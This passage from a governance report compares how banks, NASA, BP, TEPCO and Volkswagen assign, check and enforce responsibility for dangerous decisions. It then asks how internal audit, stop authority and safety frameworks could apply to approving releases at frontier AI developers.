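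Penalties are also weak evidence, because there have been so few. In the other well-known case from the regime's first seven years, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Critics see the small number of penalties as a sign that the regime is weak. Defenders say that it is meant to make managers careful beforehand, and that regulators can also keep unsuitable people out by questioning an application until the firm withdraws it. A low number of fines would fit either account. In the TSB case, though, the individual penalty went to an executive below the chief executive, as it had at HBOS.

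### Paperwork, recruitment and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The industry's main complaint is about paperwork. The Treasury's July 2025 consultation on reform received 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade bodies. Large firms described carrying out thousands of individual assessments a year to renew certificates that had become a formality, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Others objected to having to revise a manager's statement of responsibilities for temporary cover or a small change in reporting lines.

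Most of this concerns certification of the staff below senior management, and a government could cut it without changing the rule that each major responsibility has a named owner. The paperwork around the statements is harder to dismiss as waste, because an out-of-date statement is worthless after a failure, and failures often happen while one person is standing in for another.

Several firms also said that personal accountability puts off candidates from abroad, especially Americans. They mentioned slow approvals and deferred bonuses as well, so it is hard to tell how much the accountability itself matters. Approvals are not very slow now. The FCA (2026) reported that it decided 94.7 percent of applications within two months, and the PRA 98 percent. A bank loses something if fear of being blamed for a supplier's mistake leads a capable engineer to turn down the top computing job, though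 it may gain if that fear deters someone who did not intend to check the supplier.

The government and both regulators want to halve the regulatory burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. The Treasury does not explain in its response how the reduction will be measured. The changes come in two phases. The regulators made the first changes under their existing powers, and most took effect on 24 April 2026, with others on 10 July, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026). These changes ease the rules on temporary cover, the statements and maps, and the category of approval that Abarca held, among other things.

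The second phase needs an Act of Parliament. The Treasury plans to take certification out of the statute, to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, and to repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities. The regulators could then set their own requirements. Some respondents feared that without the statute firms would gradually blur who is responsible for what. The Treasury replied that regulators would keep their powers to make rules and to step in. By May 2026 the government had put the changes into a financial services bill, as HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports, and the regulators planned to consult on replacement rules once the legislation was under way.

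### Could AI developers have the same rules?

Some writers on AI governance have suggested that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should borrow from the British regime. Each developer would name a senior person responsible for each important function, and the industry would adopt a standard way of describing these jobs. A developer's map of responsibilities might show who answers for testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and deciding whether to release it. The British armed forces similarly name a "duty holder" for an activity that could kill people.

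A company could write such a map of responsibilities in a few weeks, but it is harder to put an outside body in place to enforce it. When Britain required banks to name responsible managers, banks already needed a regulator's permission to operate. Their regulators can also demand documents, reject a proposed executive and fine the firm. AI developers in Britain and the United States need no comparable licence to train or release a model. If a developer names its own managers and no outside body can reject or penalise them, they are responsible for particular tasks but accountable only to their own board.

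A regulator would also find it harder to judge "reasonable steps" at an AI developer. The PRA could measure Abarca against detailed rules on how a bank should supervise its suppliers, and against what other chief information officers would have done. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their testing methods change from one model to the next. A regulator would need to write at least some basic requirements first, or a manager could say that nobody had known what adequate testing looked like. Fines based on annual income would also mean little to founders and executives whose wealth is mostly in shares.

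A developer could name the wrong person. It might make its head of safety responsible for the risks of a release while the chief executive keeps the power to release. The head of safety would then take the blame for a decision that he or she could only advise on. To be fair and useful, the document would have to name the person who has the power to stop a release.

The British regime already covers AI systems that banks buy, because a bank's senior managers remain answerable for them. A manager who uses an outside company's model on customers' accounts is in much the same position as Abarca was with SABIS. The regulators can ask that manager what he or she did to check the developer's claims, but they cannot use the regime to question the developer's executives, who know far more about how the model was tested.

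## Independent checks and the power to stop

TSB's risk staff and internal auditors gave the board their opinions before the bank moved to its new computer system, but the decision belonged to the executives and the board. Most large companies have similar staff, and how much protection they offer depends on what they can do when managers disagree with them.

### The Three Lines Model

Companies usually organise these checks according to the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised in 2020 from the older Three Lines of Defense. The first line is the operating managers, who make and sell the product and remain responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance, security and quality, who help and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the company's controls work and reports to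 the board.

The IIA lets each company decide how to fill most of these jobs. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Line | Who hires and can dismiss its head | To whom the head reports |
|---|---|---|
| Operating managers | The chief executive (whom the board hires and dismisses) | The chief executive |
| Risk and compliance staff | Usually the chief executive, sometimes with the board's consent | The chief executive, sometimes with a direct line to the board |
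| Internal audit | The board, after hearing from management | The board, usually through its audit committee |

A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board is harder for colleagues to silence, and some financial regulators require this reporting line. But the IIA holds in *The Three Lines Model* that risk staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because they take part in its decisions when they set risk limits and write policy.

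Internal auditors have stronger protection. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit and approves the audit plan and budget. The board and the head of internal audit should meet at least once a year without executives present. Auditors also may not review their own work. If the head of internal audit temporarily runs another department, an outsider must review that department during the assignment and for the following 12 months.

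These protections have gaps. The board only gives "input" on the head auditor's performance review and pay, which leaves executives considerable influence over both. A company can also omit one of the board's listed duties if the head of internal audit agrees it is unnecessary and documents why. The standards, which took effect in January 2025 according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), are professional rules and not law.

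### Advising, delaying and stopping

The decision owner may ignore a person who can only advise. A person who can delay might demand another test or refer the matter to the board, but the project goes ahead once that is done. Stop authority is the power to prevent or halt an action until the person who holds that power, or someone with the right to overrule them, agrees that it can proceed. It therefore matters who can lift a stop as well as who can order one.

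Internal auditors have no authority to stop a product launch, because that is a management decision and their independence depends on not making such decisions. An auditor who could veto launches would share responsibility for every launch they allowed, and could no longer judge the approval process impartially. If auditors and executives disagree about a serious finding, the standards require the head of internal audit to give the board the facts, and the board decides whether to step in.

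A company that wants someone to be able to stop a dangerous product must give that power to a manager, such as a chief engineer, or keep it with the board. Chief engineers will know the product well, but their careers may depend on the people they have to stop. Requiring the board's consent to dismiss a chief engineer would help.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by the former secretary of state William Rogers, questioned nearly everyone involved in the decision to launch.

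NASA had a careful approval process. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified in writing that they were ready. Project managers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama reviewed the certification and sent their own endorsement up to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, held the final review.

The process also included a formal way to stop launches. In July 1985, after engineers found that a main seal had failed on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. He then waived it six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The constraint did little to prevent launches because the same manager could impose it and lift it without telling anyone above him.

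Marshall's managers had also decided that O-ring damage was not an "anomaly", which they would have had to report to Aldrich after each flight. The readiness papers for Challenger were several inches thick but did not mention the problem. GM's engineers similarly classed a stalling car as an inconvenience.

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They worried that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. In a first call with NASA that afternoon, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Reinartz later confirmed to the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

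A second call began at about 8:45 that evening, with 34 people taking part. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any previous flight. On the 53°F flight, sooty grease had shown that gas was getting past the main seals. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected them, argued that the cold was to blame. NASA staff asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone also pointed out that gas had got past the seals on a flight at 75°F.

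Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. At this point Thiokol could in effect stop the launch by standing by its recommendation, but its engineers could only advise their own managers.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk in private, but the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the O-rings could survive much worse damage than any seen so far, and that a backup seal would hold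 if the main one failed.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. NASA's managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views "in advisory capacity". Around 11:30, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about bad weather for the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the question a matter for his own level, and that it had been resolved.

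Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know before the launch that Thiokol had objected. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

Lund gave a more sympathetic explanation. Thiokol usually had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready. That night its managers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail, which they could not do because earlier flights had survived. The power to stop is much weaker if the person who holds it has to prove that an accident will happen, so a company should also decide in advance who has to prove what.

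### Sending the objection with the approval

Suppose NASA had required the relevant engineers' unresolved objections to be passed along with every approval, in their own words, to the person making the final decision. Kilminster's fax would then have included the 53-degree limit and the names of the engineers who still supported it. Mulloy could not have treated the dispute as settled at his level, and Aldrich and Moore would have received the objection before their 9 a.m. meeting.

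The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have refused to launch. His answer deserves some scepticism, because after seven deaths it would have been hard to say anything else. But the rule would at least have made Aldrich and Moore choose between the engineers' advice and the schedule, and made them responsible for the choice.

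Another objection did reach Aldrich that morning, and he went ahead anyway. Rockwell, which had built the shuttle's crew-carrying orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle business from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them said Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this to mean there was a small extra risk. NASA's own engineers had calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter, and they recommended launching.

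The ice did not cause the accident. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but still called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. General Donald Kutyna, a commission member, said that the question at a launch meeting is whether you are "go" or "no-go", and that "maybe" is not an answer. A form that required objectors to choose one or the other and the decision owner to reply in writing would have prevented this confusion, although Aldrich could still have made the wrong choice.

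Such a rule could easily produce too many objections. Mulloy told the commission that managers at his level dealt with many problems that Aldrich and Moore never heard about. NASA could have limited the rule by severity, as suggested for GM, and applied it only to parts whose failure would destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. It already kept a list of these parts, and the O-rings had been on it since 1982.

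The objection should also stay in the file without anyone having to insist on it. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, Thiokol's engineers would have had to contradict their bosses in front of their most important customer to speak up. Boisjoly told the commission that he had had his say and accepted management's right to decide. If the original recommendation had stayed in the file automatically, he would not have needed to fight for it again.

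### Texas City and the Baker Panel

Thiokol's engineers saw the danger, but their managers overruled them. Senior managers at the oil company BP could not have seen the danger there from the number they were watching.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of its five American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the review panel, which reported in January 2007.

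The Baker Panel found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and burns. Process safety means preventing large leaks, fires and explosions, which are so rare that a refinery can go for years without one while its equipment decays. Getting workers to hold handrails might lower the injury rate without making an explosion less likely.

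BP's checks were weak as well. The panel criticised the qualifications of BP's process safety auditors, the scope of their audits, the reliance on internal staff and the limited review of the findings. BP sometimes failed to fix the problems its auditors identified. The panel also concluded that the board had not ensured that management had an effective process safety system. Shareholders later alleged a similar failing at Boeing.

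The panel made ten recommendations. It wanted BP's leaders to set clear expectations and hold managers accountable for process safety. It also wanted better audits, and indicators that might give warning before an accident, such as the number of overdue inspections. It asked the board to publish the company's progress and to appoint an independent monitor, who would report to the board every year for at least five years.

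### Deepwater Horizon

BP accepted the recommendations. The board appointed Duane Wilson, a panel member, as its independent monitor, and the company began introducing a common system for managing its operations. But the work was incomplete even at Texas City. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP about $87 million, saying it had not corrected hazards it had promised to fix after the explosion and had committed new violations. BP contested this.

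On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. The Baker Panel had examined only refineries, and Wilson's job covered the same five sites, so he was not reporting to the board on drilling. But the panel's point about injury rates also applied to oil rigs. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work.

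The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found in January 2011 that BP's managers had not properly assessed the risks of late changes to the well's design and procedures. More thorough reform might have caught this failure, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the blowout.

Anyone on the rig had the authority to stop unsafe work. Hours before the explosion, the crew tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings indicated that it was not, but the men in charge accepted a harmless explanation. BP had no standard procedure for interpreting the test. Workers will not use their power to stop work if they believe the well is safe, so the rig also needed a rule that an abnormal reading would halt work until an engineer elsewhere had checked the reading.

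Later that year BP set up a central safety division, with specialists inside the company's operating units and the power to intervene in the units' work. Its head reported to the chief executive, so safety staff would still find it hard to use that power on a project the chief executive wanted.

### Internal audit at AI developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that AI developers should adopt internal audit, an ordinary part of corporate governance, before inventing new mechanisms. He starts from the familiar problem that directors depend on executives for most of what they know. An internal auditor can tell the board how far to trust a chief risk officer's report of how large a risk is.

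He thinks this matters more in AI because the methods for measuring risk are immature. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but they may leave out an important test, and lab results may not predict how a model behaves in use. The people who build a model often test it too, at least during training, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. An internal auditor could question how the company chose its tests and sit in when staff discuss the results.

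Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Several developers had promised to pause work on a model if their safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is only meeting the policy's formal requirements. Auditors could also take confidential reports from employees who are afraid to raise a concern with their managers, and pass these to the board.

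Schuett concedes three limits:

- Audits add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing its GPT-4 model, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months.
- Executives can capture the auditors through informal pressure, even when the auditors formally report to the board. He therefore wants outside auditors and testers as well.
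- The benefits depend on the auditors' skill and willingness to find faults, and few people know both auditing and AI. Developers would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

Schuett argues that a delay can be in a developer's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Google's parent company lost after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example, because the mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous and people noticed them at once. A developer that fears losing customers to a faster rival may still decide that a delay would cost more than an early release. Schuett does not want to rely on voluntary adoption and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function.

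The evidence that internal audit would prevent a dangerous release is weak. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. He also acknowledges nobody has developed a method for auditing frontier AI. TSB had internal auditors and BP had process safety auditors, but neither group prevented its company's failure.

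Audit also works too slowly to settle an argument just before a release. An internal auditor at NASA would probably not have been on the call with Thiokol, and could not have stopped the launch. But in the autumn of 1985, an auditor comparing the launch constraints with the readiness papers could have noticed that one manager kept waiving his own constraint and that his superiors did not know. An auditor at an AI developer could look for the same pattern in safety tests by checking who may waive a failed result and whether the person who approves the release finds out.

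## What happens to the people responsible

The consequences that make an executive or director accountable differ in who can impose them and what that body has to prove.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of post | The board for executives, shareholders for directors | Often nothing beyond lost confidence, though a German supervisory board needs an important reason to remove a manager early |
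| Withheld or reclaimed pay | The board, under a contract, a company policy or a legal rule | Whatever event the contract, policy or rule names |
| Disqualification | A court or regulator | Usually that the person is unfit for the role |
| Civil damages | A court, if the company sues or shareholders sue for it | A breach of duty that caused a loss, and for Delaware's duty of oversight also bad faith |
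| Criminal conviction | A criminal court, usually after a prosecutor brings charges | Every part of the offence to the criminal standard, often including knowledge or intent |

Losing the job is usually the quickest consequence, because few people have to agree and nobody has to prove much. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, resigned within days of the company admitting in September 2015 that it had falsified diesel emissions tests. In September 2026, two leaders of a Japanese nuclear operator stepped down amid a scandal over tampered earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026). A resignation can also limit how much gets explained, because the board loses its easiest way to make that person answer questions.

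Rules on reclaiming executive pay mostly concern errors in company accounts. Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives earned on financial figures the company later had to correct, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A dangerous product does not trigger the rule if the company reported its profits accurately. Boards can adopt their own policies for reclaiming pay when customers are harmed, but they must then be willing to enforce them against colleagues.

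A British court can ban an unfit director from running companies for two to 15 years. This protects the next company but has little effect on an executive close to retirement.

### Who pays the damages

Directors who lose or settle a lawsuit rarely pay with their own money. Delaware lets a company indemnify directors who acted in good faith, meaning it can cover their legal costs and most sums they owe to outsiders. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can generally cover only the legal costs, because any damages are owed to the company itself.

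Under directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, the company pays for the policy and the insurer pays the damages, as happened in the Boeing settlement. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 American cases over 25 years in which non-executive directors of public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves.

Directors' and officers' insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing, which gives both sides a reason to settle early. If a judge found the wrongdoing deliberate, the directors could lose their cover and the company could lose its best chance of being paid. These cases therefore often end in a large payment with no ruling on who did what.

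Some countries try to make individuals pay part of the cost themselves. If a German company insures its management board, the policy must leave each member to pay at least 10 percent of any loss, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay. Members may buy private insurance for that share, which largely defeats the purpose of the rule. British financial regulators are stricter and forbid firms to pay their staff's fines or insure against them, so the former TSB executive had to pay his £81,620 fine himself.

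But insurance also makes capable people more willing to join a board, and an insurer can pay far more than most executives could.

### TEPCO and the tsunami estimate

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's audit board did not sue the company's former leaders, so a group of shareholders did in March 2012, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. The five defendants included former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and former president Masataka Shimizu.

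In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, or about $97 billion, Fortune (2022) reported. More than half was to compensate victims, and the rest was for decommissioning the plant and cleaning up. The award was thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit, according to TerraDaily's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). The four retired executives could never have paid more than a tiny fraction of it.

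The central dispute was about a long-term assessment of earthquake risk that the Japanese government published in 2002. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) links the assessment to an estimate of a tsunami up to 15.6 metres high, close to the height of the roughly 15-metre tsunami that struck the plant. In 2008 TEPCO decided to have outside civil engineers study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime.

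The shareholders argued that the research was sound enough to act on, but the executives said it was not credible. Judge Yoshihide Asakura sided with the shareholders in 2022. He found that the company's leaders had failed to prepare properly and thought they could have made the main buildings watertight while the engineers worked.

On 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court reversed a lower court's decision and rejected damage claims against utility executives over the Fukushima disaster. Judge Toshikazu Kino held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

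The Tokyo District Court had already acquitted three of the men in 2019: Katsumata and former vice-presidents Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. An appeal court upheld the acquittals. These rulings and the 2022 civil judgment could both stand because a conviction requires stronger proof, although The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* describes them as at odds. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

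How certain a warning needs to be depends partly on what the company would have to do in response. The criminal judges considered whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down, which would have been extremely expensive. Asakura had cheaper measures in mind. If, for illustration, the chance of such a tsunami were one in a thousand each year, then with 13.3 trillion yen at stake the expected loss would be about 13 billion yen a year. That would justify installing many watertight doors, but perhaps not closing a plant that a large region relied on for electricity.

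By this reasoning, the case for interim protection was strong even if the forecast was unreliable. The executives' best reply is that this judgment reflects hindsight bias, since large companies receive many alarming estimates about disasters that never happen. Whether sealed doors would have kept the reactors cool is a separate engineering question.

TEPCO's former leaders have so far not had to pay for the disaster themselves, though the shareholders said after the 2025 ruling that they would appeal to the Supreme Court. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine of the evacuees' lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. This left in place rulings that TEPCO must pay damages and the government need not.

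### Volkswagen's settlements

Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and switched it to a cleaner mode. On the road, the cars emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide. The affair involved about 11 million vehicles and had cost the group about €32.2 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Urteil II ZR 154/23* (2025), a judgment by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice).

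In June 2021 Volkswagen settled with two former executives. Winterkorn agreed to contribute €11.2 million and Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, €4.1 million. Stadler would cover all of his share, and Winterkorn part of his, by giving up claims against the companies. Together the contributions came to about 0.05 percent of the loss. Winterkorn earned about €15 million a year between 2012 and 2014, so his share equaled roughly nine months' pay.

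The insurers agreed to add about €270 million. ADVANT Beiten, a law firm, puts the whole package at around €288 million, which is less than 1 percent of the loss. In return, Volkswagen promised never to pursue its other current and former board members over the affair.

German law requires shareholders to approve such settlements, and they did so in July 2021 with more than 99 percent of the vote. Three large shareholders held about 90 percent of the voting rights, but the small shareholders who voted also approved the settlements by almost as large a majority. The SdK, an association of German investors, and other minority shareholders challenged the settlements in court.

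On 30 September 2025, the Federal Court of Justice struck down the approval of the insurers' deal because the meeting's agenda had not mentioned the promise to spare the other board members. Volkswagen had explained the promise in a report later in the same document, but the judges held that this was not enough. They sent the approvals of the Winterkorn and Stadler settlements back to a lower court, which must decide whether Volkswagen properly answered shareholders' questions about the two men's wealth. Their wealth matters because €11.2 million might be all that a person could pay or only a small part of it.

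The court held that judges should review such settlements only for abuse, and it did not find that the executives had paid too little. It reasoned that German law does not require directors to be held liable regardless of the consequences. Shareholders may reasonably prefer a modest sum to years of litigation that keep a scandal in the news and distract management.

Fassbach (2025) reported that the SdK considered the ruling a major success for shareholder protection. Volkswagen stressed that the defects were formal, and told Insurance Journal that it wanted to reach the same outcome again. In March 2026 it signed a new agreement with the insurers for €277.7 million, which included much the same promise to the other board members. This time it put the promise in the agenda for its June meeting. ADVANT Beiten reports that the SdK has sued over the June resolutions too.

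The invitation to that meeting, Volkswagen (2026), defends the promise on the grounds that it costs the company nothing. Lawyers hired by the company had found breaches of duty only by Winterkorn and Stadler, and judged both men negligent. The lawyers may have been right, but no independent investigator has checked their findings. A court appointed a special auditor in 2017 to examine what the two boards knew and when. The auditor withdrew because of age and the court named a replacement in 2020, but the order for an audit no longer stood after decisions by Germany's constitutional court in 2022.

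Volkswagen did not ask shareholders to reconfirm Stadler's settlement. Most of his €4.1 million consisted of pay he had given up, which turned out to be worthless because his criminal conviction meant that the pay was never due to him.

### The criminal cases

Stadler received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. The verdict is final, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

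A court in Braunschweig convicted four other former managers of fraud in May 2025, after 174 days of hearings and about 150 witnesses. DWN's *Urteile im VW-Skandal* reports that the former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison, and a former manager of drive electronics two years and seven months. A former board member responsible for development received a suspended sentence of one year and three months. The fourth defendant, a head of department, also avoided prison. These verdicts are under appeal.

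The fifth Braunschweig trial began on 24 November 2026 with six defendants. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the illegal software and failing in their duty to stop the cars' production and sale. Criminal law can therefore punish managers for not using their authority to stop a product, as well as for taking part in the deception. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that lawyers for two of the defendants rejected the charges and criticized the long delay since the 2021 indictment. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, more than 13 years after the fraud came to light.

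Winterkorn may never face a verdict. The court has provisionally halted his case because of his health, and he denies any criminal responsibility.

### Deterrence or concealment

Supporters of personal consequences point out that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, many of whom knew nothing about the decision, while the managers may keep years of salary and bonuses. In another of the Braunschweig trials, prosecutors allege that the defendants wanted high profits because their bonuses depended on them, according to MOPO's *Diesel-Prozess geht weiter*. If that is true, a penalty on Volkswagen would have done little to deter them. Many people also think it unjust that a company can pay billions for wrongdoing while nobody in it loses anything.

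Opponents of punishing individuals worry that frightened employees will hide mistakes. For this reason, aviation regulators give up some penalties in return for information. In the United States, pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation. At GM, by contrast, the dismissals after the ignition-switch inquiry reportedly made staff more afraid for their jobs.

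The other danger is that punishment falls on whoever is easiest to convict. The managers sentenced in Braunschweig in 2025 consider themselves scapegoats, cash.ch reports. At their trial, engineers testified that they had warned of the consequences, while their bosses maintained that nobody had ever discussed anything illegal. People convicted of fraud often feel unfairly treated, and the engine developers may well have been the most to blame. But engineers who design a system leave emails and technical drawings that can be used as evidence, while the only evidence against a chief executive may be their name on a distribution list. A law that punishes only those who knew about the wrongdoing will tend to convict people below the top, and it gives the people at the top a reason to avoid asking about it.

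These arguments apply to different people. An engineer who reports a bad test result needs protection, or the next engineer who finds one will keep quiet. A senior executive is paid to find out about bad results and has the authority to act on them, so it makes sense to penalise one who avoided finding out. That is much harder with a criminal charge, which usually requires proof of knowledge, than with a rule like the one requiring senior managers at British banks to take reasonable steps.

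The evidence on whether personal consequences change behaviour is thin, and the best-known studies concern accounting. Nevada shields directors from liability more than other states do. In *What Happens in Nevada?*, Barzuza and Smith (2014) found that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely than those incorporated elsewhere to publish accounts that they later had to correct. However, companies choose where to incorporate, so Nevada may simply attract companies that are already careless.

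Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) examined American companies that had voluntarily adopted rules for reclaiming executives' pay. Once the rules were in place, managers manipulated profits less through accounting estimates but more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending. Total manipulation did not fall. This fits the concealment argument quite well, because managers seem to have switched to methods the rules did not cover. Neither study measured whether products became safer.

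### Judging the decision or the result

In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Yoichiro Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely and damaging. If courts judged directors by results, their liability would depend largely on luck. Two boards could ignore the same flood forecast, and only the one whose coast flooded would be liable. Many lawyers therefore prefer to judge directors by how they made their decisions, as Delaware's courts do.

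A Japanese court has since applied this idea to another nuclear operator. Shareholders of Hokuriku Electric Power tried to block the planned restart of two reactors at its Shika plant after the 2024 Noto earthquake, arguing that the company's leaders had not properly assessed the risk of an accident. The Toyama District Court refused to block the restart. Judge Toshichika Yaguchi said directors would not normally breach their duty of care if they decided to restart "after experts examined safety", according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*.

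Judging the process is fairer than waiting to see whether the plant has an accident, and it lets a court examine the decision while there is still time to change it. But it relies heavily on the experts. Directors could choose agreeable ones, or ask them a narrow question, and still have records that look respectable. Some of the reviews behind TSB's migration were narrow, for example. A court therefore needs to examine what the directors asked and whether they followed up awkward answers.

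Courts can disagree even when they judge how executives made a decision rather than how it turned out. Both civil courts in the TEPCO case asked what careful executives should have done with the information available before 2011, and they reached opposite answers. They disagreed about how reliable a forecast must be before a company has to act on it. A company can reduce that uncertainty by deciding beforehand how much evidence will trigger a temporary precaution and how much will trigger a shutdown. Executives who then ignored their own threshold would find it hard to argue that they were being judged in hindsight.

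The standard can also vary with the penalty. Prison should require proof of a guilty mind or very serious negligence, and damages should require proof of a breach of duty. A board can replace a chief executive without any such proof, because it has decided after a disaster that the company needs a different leader.

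## Who can approve or stop a model at AI developers

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a shuttle launch is the release of a new model to people outside the company. If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back model files that it has published for anyone to download.

Large developers have written policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The table shows its findings on Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI alongside OpenAI's own account of its process up to November 2026. "Unclear" marks points where Stelling and colleagues found little or no detail.

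| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (staff) | "OpenAI Leadership" | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Briefings on safety tests for major releases, and any reports it asks for |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff, in written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No board risk committee, and no stated veto | The same reports, which also go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
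| Google (2025 framework) | Unclear | Unclear ("appropriate corporate governance bodies") | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Company leaders from several fields, sometimes with outside experts | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No structured reports described |

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

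### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing threats worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new kinds of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development.

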